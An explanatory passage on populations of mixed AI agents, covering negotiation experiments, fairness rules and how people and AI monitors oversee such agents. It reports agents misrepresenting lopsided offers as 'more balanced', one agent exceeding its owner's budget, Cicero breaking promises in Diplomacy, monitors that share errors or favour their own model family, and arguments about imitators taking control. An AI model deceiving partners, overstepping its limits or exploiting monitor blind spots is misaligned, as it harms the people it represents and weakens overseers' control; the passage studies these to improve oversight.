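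Erdogan and colleagues tested ten recent models with different amounts of information. In the trading game, two agents exchange goods that they value differently. Pairs of GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 98% of the largest possible total gain when they knew only the ranking of their partner's preferences. They achieved 91% when they knew their partner's exact values, because they more often made counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced their partner's by more. Claude Sonnet 5 instead improved from 72% to 86%, because the extra information helped it find better trades.

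The losses were greater in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Exact values reduced the gains from 95% to 64% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7. Sellers asked for more, buyers offered less, and trades that would have benefited both sides fell through.

Deals can also become less fair as they become more common. In price negotiations, Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal with the Nash product, scaled so that an equal split gets 1. With up to six messages, copies of Grok 4.7 reached agreement 80% of the time when told only that a profitable price existed, and their deals averaged 0.89. When given exact values, they always agreed, but their deals averaged 0.17, the score of a 96–4 split.

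The team also paired different models with each other. In auctions, all six pairings of four models did worse with exact values, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. In trading, the effect of exact values depended on the pair. GPT-5.1 paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in markets that favoured one side, while Claude Sonnet 5 paired with Grok 4.3 gained 11 to 24 points across all the markets. None of the models was specifically trained to bargain as people do, so these results show how differently trained agents interact, but not how humanlikeness affects bargaining.

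### Does the losing side notice?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees. The team ran the market four times, twice with only Claude Opus 4.5 and twice with each participant having a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

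For the same item, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when a Haiku agent sold it and $65 for the same bicycle when an Opus agent sold it.

Participants rated the deals after seeing the results of all four runs, without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People can judge whether a price seems reasonable, but they have little way of knowing what a better agent would have achieved.

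Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once the team adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the choice of model affected results more than the instructions did. This market's main weakness was that the agents knew too little about what people wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent could correctly predict which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

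Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that in Zhu and colleagues' simulated shopping, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match. A much larger loss came from an agent that ignored its $500 budget for a phone and agreed to pay $900. A user would notice that mistake immediately, unlike a price a few dollars too high.

Agents sometimes object to a bad deal. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-5.1 made a counteroffer that raised its own share from 27% to 93% and called it "more balanced". The other agent protested, and they settled on a more equal split.

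### Cicero

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, is the best-known attempt to combine humanlike play with negotiation. It played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players can send each other private messages. One part of the system planned moves, with a penalty for departing from human play. A language model trained on human messages wrote to the other players about those plans. In 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice its human opponents' average.

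Later studies rated Cicero's cooperation less highly. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that Cicero consistently outplayed people in about two dozen games but struggled with persuasion and deception. They concluded that it won mainly through strategy. Park, Goldstein and colleagues argued in *AI Deception* that Cicero broke promises. In one game, it agreed with Germany to move against England, then assured England of its support.

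These criticisms are compatible, because breaking a promise doesn't take much skill at persuasion. Meta trained the language model to describe the moves Cicero was planning at the time, but the planner could change them later. A human ally who took a message as a commitment could therefore be let down, even if the message was accurate when Cicero sent it.

### Fairness rules, commitments and mediators

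Developers could spare their agents a dispute over fairness by agreeing on a rule in advance, but many agents will meet without such an agreement. Stastny and colleagues therefore built agents that accept several fairness rules. When one of these agents sees its partner following a different rule that it also accepts, it picks a rule again at random instead of punishing the partner. In the repeated game with payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2), coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable rule in common.

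A flexible agent is open to exploitation, though. Suppose that each player in this game either insists on its favourite outcome or is flexible, and that two flexible players choose each outcome half the time. Ignoring the rounds they lose while settling on a rule, the average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 insists on S | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
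| **Player 1 is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem. For both players, insisting is the better choice only if the partner has more than a two-thirds chance of being flexible, so an agent surrounded by clones with fixed habits should usually give way.

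Developers also have to decide how hard an agent should press its advantage. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. Human lawyers can rely on professional customs that both sides know, but an agent that follows similar customs could lose out to one that doesn't.

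A commitment can help an agent resist pressure, but only if the other agent understands and believes it. If a responder in the ultimatum game commits to rejecting anything below 5, a proposer that knows this will offer 5. But a proposer that still expects the responder to be a copy of itself will offer 1, and both will get nothing. If both sides commit first to incompatible demands, they also get nothing.

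A mediator can use private information without sharing it with the other side. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that looks for the trade with the largest total gain and needs both agents to accept it. With exact values, the results were nearly optimal. On the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better with less information.

This mediator applies the utilitarian rule, so it works only if both agents will accept the result. A reward-trained agent might accept any trade that leaves it better off, but a humanlike agent might reject one that gives nearly all the gain to the other side, as people reject low offers in the ultimatum game.

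## What does a mixed population mean for oversight?

The people who oversee a group of agents have to decide what to trust each one with, notice when something goes wrong, and give feedback that developers may use in later training. All of this is harder in a mixed population. An overseer can easily misread an agent that sounds human but doesn't act like a person. Agents that do well when tested alone may behave differently in a group. After a failure, the agents may give honest accounts that conflict with each other.

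### Reading an agent as a person

People have a lifetime of practice at predicting other people, and they seem to apply it to language models too. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make nine economic choices and then predict the average choice GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In a prisoner's dilemma, 57% of participants cooperated. Participants expected GPT-4o to cooperate 51% of the time, but it did so only 10% of the time. When they could share 100 tokens with a stranger, participants gave 27 on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

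Another 300 people, asked to predict other people's choices instead, expected 56% to cooperate, and 55% did. An overseer would therefore probably be quite good at predicting an AI that faithfully imitated people, although the experiment didn't include such an AI. People tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they had chosen themselves, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. Newer models may choose more like people, but He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own preferences onto them.

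*LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people naturally assume there is a mind behind fluent, responsive language because, for most of history, almost all of it came from people. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), telling users that they are dealing with a machine may not help much if its voice or marketing suggests otherwise. In a mixed population, this assumption can lead an overseer to trust the wrong agents, because a language model can still write like a person after a great deal of reward training, while a driving agent cloned from human drivers produces no words.

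He and colleagues also show that improving an agent can leave a user who misjudges it worse off. Suppose a user can make a safe default choice, with an average loss of 1, or delegate to an agent, with a loss of b², where b is the distance between the agent's choice and the one the user would want. The user thinks this distance is half what it really is, and so expects a loss of b²/4. If b is 2.1, the user expects a loss of 1.10 and sensibly doesn't delegate. If developers reduce b to 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.90 and delegates, but the actual loss is 3.61.

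Overseers can also generalise badly from the successes they see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives the example of a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who assumes it can do all mathematics will give it all three kinds of problem, and if they are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong. A weaker model that can only do arithmetic will make no mistakes if the user gives it nothing else. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how seeing one answer changed people's expectations about another question. When mistakes were heavily penalised, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them.

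### Feedback on what the evaluator thinks happened

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe how wrong beliefs distort feedback. Let ξ be everything that an agent did, λ(ξ) a list of how strongly each relevant feature was present, and R a list of how much the evaluator values each feature. The true value of the behaviour is:

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩

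The brackets mean that each feature's strength is multiplied by its value and the results are added up. But the evaluator sees only an observation o, and forms a belief ε(o) about which features were present. The feedback is therefore:

G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

The evaluator's values are the same in both formulas, so the feedback can be wrong even if the evaluator is honest and knows exactly what they want.

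In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator overlooks a security flaw in a program. Suppose the evaluator values a working program at 4 and a security flaw at −10 (these numbers are invented). All three programs below work.

| Program | Has a security flaw | Evaluator sees the flaw | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | No | – | 4 |
| **B** | Yes | No | 4 |
| **C** | Yes | Yes | −6 |

If a learner gets feedback only on A and B and takes it at face value, it will infer that flaws don't matter. If it accounts for the evaluator having missed the flaw in B, it can't infer anything about flaws, and it might settle on a reward that favours them. Program C solves the problem, because −6 − 4 = −10. The score for B then does no harm, as long as the learner accounts for what the evaluator believed about B.

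In general, feedback can't distinguish the true values R from R + R′ if adding R′ wouldn't change any score, which is the case when ⟨ε(o), R′⟩ is zero for every observation o.

In a mixed population, an evaluator's beliefs may be accurate for some agents and wrong for others. An evaluator who judges the Tartu self-play car like a human driver could easily mistake its habit of giving way on the main road for courtesy. Rewarding that habit would teach the car to ignore right of way even more often. The same evaluator might judge a humanlike car correctly. Developers would then need a separate model of the evaluator's beliefs for each kind of agent. Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to estimate evaluators' beliefs, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

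### Testing agents alone and together

Akkil and colleagues, who built the simulated towns described earlier, argue that developers should assess the safety of a whole deployed system, including the agents, their environment and the feedback between them. They cite mathematical results showing that training and filtering can't guarantee good behaviour. One result is that if a model has any chance of behaving in some way, a prompt of limited length can bring that behaviour out. In a long-running population, other agents constantly supply prompts that no developer planned. Akkil and colleagues also support their argument with the differences between their mixed town and the single-model ones.

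The mathematical results show that training isn't enough, but they don't show that testing the whole system would be. Any test covers a limited number of situations. The towns are weak evidence for testing agents together because each has only one published run. The naming games are stronger evidence because they were more controlled, and some preferences appeared only after copies of a model had interacted. That is a good reason to test agents together, but individual tests are still needed because a failure in a group doesn't show which agent to fix.

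Testing every possible group is rarely practical. With four models and ten agents, there are 286 possible mixes, even before deciding which agent gets which role. Akkil and colleagues tried five. If agents meet only in random pairs and nothing carries over between meetings, ten pairings are enough to predict them all. Let M_ij be the average score when models i and j meet, and pᵢ the share of the population that uses model i. In a large population, the average score is:

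Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼM_ij

This formula fails in a town where agents remember each other, form alliances and vote. Testers have to run whole groups instead, starting with the mixes they expect in practice, and repeat the tests when a developer updates one of the models. Akkil and colleagues found that their towns had visibly diverged within the first week, so a short trial might give early warning of trouble, although five towns are too few to show how reliable that warning would be.

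### When agents' accounts conflict

In the earlier Hanabi example, a humanlike player gives a hint to warn against discarding a card, and its self-play partner reads it as a signal to play the card. If both could explain themselves, each explanation would be correct under that player's own convention. The overseer therefore needs to find out where their expectations differed, rather than which player is telling the truth.

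Overseers can start with a cross-play matrix, a table of the scores M_ij for pairs of agents, including each agent paired with a copy of itself. If a mixed pair scores lower than both matched pairs, as in the Forced Coordination kitchen, lack of skill can't fully explain the failure. If it scores between them, as in Asymmetric Advantages, a difference in skill could be enough to explain the result.

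The matrix doesn't show who misunderstood whom. To find out, an overseer can ask each agent before every move how likely the others are to take each possible action, then compare its answers with what they do. If agent A predicts B badly but B predicts A well, the problem is probably A's model of B. Asking A what it thinks B expects it to do can reveal second-order errors, like the one in the example of the two cars at the junction.

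Agents may not answer such questions well. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that language models could predict and explain reward-trained agents only to some extent, and that their understanding could get worse as tasks became more complex. The models it tested are now old. An agent's answer may also differ from the expectation that guides its actions, so the overseer should check whether those actions fit its prediction.

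Self-reports about past events need the same check. In the paired risk task, Okada and colleagues had agents divide the credit or blame between themselves and their partner after every round. Like people, the agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the difference was smaller. People with more of this bias also tended to give less weight to their partner's interests when choosing. Among the agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the partners' choices differed. Okada and colleagues therefore warn against relying on such reports for oversight.

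They recommend examining behaviour step by step. In their own study, the agents' lack of reciprocity showed up only in a step-by-step analysis, not in their average choices. Akkil and colleagues' platform keeps records that would allow a similar check. Each agent has notes on how much it trusts every other agent, and a separate log contains every action, message and vote. An overseer could compare what two agents have noted about each other with what they did.

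| Evidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| **Low scores with every partner, including copies** | Lack of skill |
| **Good scores with copies, but low scores and poor predictions in mixed pairs** | Different conventions or unfamiliar situations |
| **Good predictions but low scores** | Conflicting interests, or a poor convention that both follow |
| **Actions that don't fit the agent's stated predictions** | Unreliable self-reports |

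### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Overseers can also use AI monitors. A monitor that resembles the agent it watches may understand it better, but it may also share its errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

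Here c_obs is the proportion of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the proportion expected by chance. If two models are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If they match on 91% of questions, then k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions. Each model gets 10% of questions wrong, so it would share 55% of its errors with the other, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

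Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, also accounts for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. After adjusting for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

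Stronger models trained on a weaker model's answers also tended to improve more on tasks where the two had been less alike. But across 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations from tests with fixed answers, so they may not carry over to monitoring agents at work.

The benefit of similarity has been studied less, but a calculation shows when it would outweigh the problem of shared errors. Suppose a similar monitor understands 90% of an agent's actions but shares half of its errors. If understanding an action and sharing an error are independent, this monitor catches 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the errors. A less similar monitor that understands only 60% of the actions but shares a tenth of the errors catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If the less similar monitor understood less than half of the actions, the similar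 one would catch more.

Using several monitors helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. By this measure, human annotators were more independent than the models. Kohli's panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best member beat the panel.

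Choosing monitors from different companies isn't a reliable way to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among models from the same developer. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family. The second checker whose errors overlapped least helped most, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for the one whose errors overlapped most. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from mixing families. Retraining the same base model from a different random start didn't help much either.

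An overseer should measure which errors a monitor shares with the agents it will watch. CAPA, a measure of model similarity, isn't ideal for this because it also counts agreement on correct answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that counts only shared wrong answers. In a mixed population, a monitor will usually resemble some agents more than others. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family, so a monitor could be lenient with agents like itself and report the rest more often.

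### Does imitating people make agents safer?

If overseers understand humanlike agents better, they may want as many of them as possible. Researchers disagree about whether imitating people would also make very capable agents safe. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An agent that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from one.

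Most of the objections Cohen and Hutter discuss describe how part of an imitator could come to pursue its own goals. They attribute one such argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky: predicting people well requires choosing what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Since most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, the part that makes these choices would try to take control of the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. The simplest model that fits this experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to take control.

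Another objection, attributed to Krueger, is that planning as well as possible may be simpler to learn than planning with human limitations. An ideal learner would reject the idea that people plan as well as possible, because human records contain no takeovers. But a neural network might learn to plan before it learned people's limits, and be dangerous in the meantime. These arguments are about systems that don't exist yet, and no experiment has settled them.

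Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their argument covers only extinction, not ordinary harm. People commit fraud and collude, and a good imitation of them might too. The argument also assumes accurate imitation, which is least likely in the unfamiliar situations that reward-trained agents can create. Thousands of copies of an imitator may also do things that no single person could.

Keeping a reward-trained agent close to an anchor policy gives only limited protection against rare disasters. Suppose people would do something disastrous in one task in a million. An agent whose KL divergence from human behaviour over a whole task is 1 nat could do the same thing in up to about 9.5% of tasks.

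### Too many agents to review

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them (approval fatigue). They also get less practice at the work itself, so they become worse at spotting mistakes and taking over. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

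More agents leave a reviewer less time for each decision. If ten agents each ask for approval every five minutes, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each request has no time for anything else. With 20 agents, the reviewer has only 15 seconds per request. The reviewer also has to follow what the agents tell each other, since one may fail to pass on information that another needs. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper takes much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and from people using a single AI system. It doesn't measure how quickly review gets worse as the number of agents grows.

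Careless approvals can do lasting damage if developers use them as training data. In Lang and Forré's terms, a tired reviewer's approval is feedback on what the reviewer assumed the agent was doing. The agent may then learn that the actions nobody checked were good.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add pauses at important decisions and design displays that help a reviewer catch up on what has happened. Organisations should rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the work they oversee. These measures take time, and Akkil and colleagues object that continuous human oversight would limit a system to human speed.

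A person would have less to review if several AI monitors checked everything and passed on only the cases they disagreed about. This would miss errors that all the monitors share. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 questions, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong.
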